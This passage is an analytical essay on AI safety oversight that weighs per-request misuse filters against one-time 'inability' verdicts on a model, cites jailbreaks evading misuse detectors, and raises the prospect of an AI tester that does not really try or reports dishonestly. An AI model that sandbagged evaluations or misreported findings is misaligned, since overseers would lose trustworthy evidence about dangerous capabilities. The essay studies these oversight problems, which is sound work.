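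An AI tester that finds a dangerous ability can often demonstrate it with a working attack, which people can believe without trusting the tester. But if the tester reports finding nothing, people have to trust that it was capable enough, that it tried, and that it reported honestly. Supervising the tester is therefore another scalable oversight problem.

Judging whether a model can carry out some attack is somewhat easier than judging every answer a superhuman model gives. Two AI systems could debate the question, and the one arguing that the model can carry out the attack would win by producing a working example in a safe environment. A developer could reward such demonstrations heavily and use testers from different companies, which would make it harder for them all to fail in the same way. The side arguing for inability still couldn't demonstrate it directly, so its case would depend on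 how hard the other side had tried.

The people who approve a release also need to understand the evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that a decision-maker write down what they don't understand and prove that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. This could expose an executive who had merely accepted an AI-written report. But nobody has yet tried the paper's tests on real decision-makers, and no test of understanding can help if no person can understand the argument.

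### One verdict per model or one per request

A developer that relies on refusals needs the system to handle every dangerous request correctly, even when people try to deceive it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that existing jailbreaks got past every misuse detector in a Google DeepMind study on cyberattacks more than 1% of the time. Relying on inability takes only one correct judgment about the model, but that judgment has to hold for every prompt and any tool people might add later.

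The errors also have different consequences. Imagine 1,000 attackers who each make one independent attempt at the same catastrophic attack. If a filter misses 1% of the attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

*1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 99.996%*

If the developer instead relies on an inability argument and is 99% sure it is correct, there is a 1% chance that the model has the ability, in which case all 1,000 attackers might succeed. Both defenses let through at most ten attacks on average, but the inability argument leaves a 99% chance that none succeed. That is a large advantage when the goal is to prevent even one success. Even if the developer were only 80% sure, the inability argument would be safer than the filter by that measure once there were more than about 22 attempts.

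The comparison overstates the case for inability because a developer can notice that a filter is failing, ban the attackers and improve it, but may not learn that an inability argument is wrong until someone uses the ability. The comparison also assumes the 80% or 99% confidence, and nobody knows how to justify such a figure for a superhuman general model.

The case that inability is a real gain rests largely on time and caution. A filter has to judge each request within seconds, with little enough compute to screen millions of them, while a developer can spend months on one model and bring in outside experts. The developer can also withhold the model if the evidence is unclear, whereas a filter that blocked every unclear request would turn away many honest users. Some of the evidence also doesn't require judging the model's answers. The argument about the chess engine depends on what the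 engine learned and can output, and a random code stays secret however capable the model is.

Showing that a model is unable to help with misuse is arguably the same problem as filtering requests, moved to another place. The single verdict on the model has to be right about every request people could send, while a filter has to be right only about those they actually send. The developer must also know which abilities to look for. Writing about the December cryptography findings in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz warns that AI will gain new abilities in ways people were not considering in advance. A verdict on a fixed model may also not stay valid for long, since Lee and colleagues point out that new prompts, settings or further training can change a model's behavior qualitatively.

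The second case is stronger for general superhuman models. Once a model can work out things it was never taught, training records can no longer show that it lacks a capability, and the developer has to test what it can do. Those tests depend on elicitation, the model's honesty or other AI systems, and relying on any of these again requires supervising something more capable than the supervisor.

The gain is real for less general systems and for knowledge that a model can't easily derive. But the best kinds of evidence are rarely available for the same danger. Computers can score cyberattacks, but training records are little help in judging whether a model can hack. The records are more informative about biological weapons, but no safe test can confirm that a model is unable to help make them.
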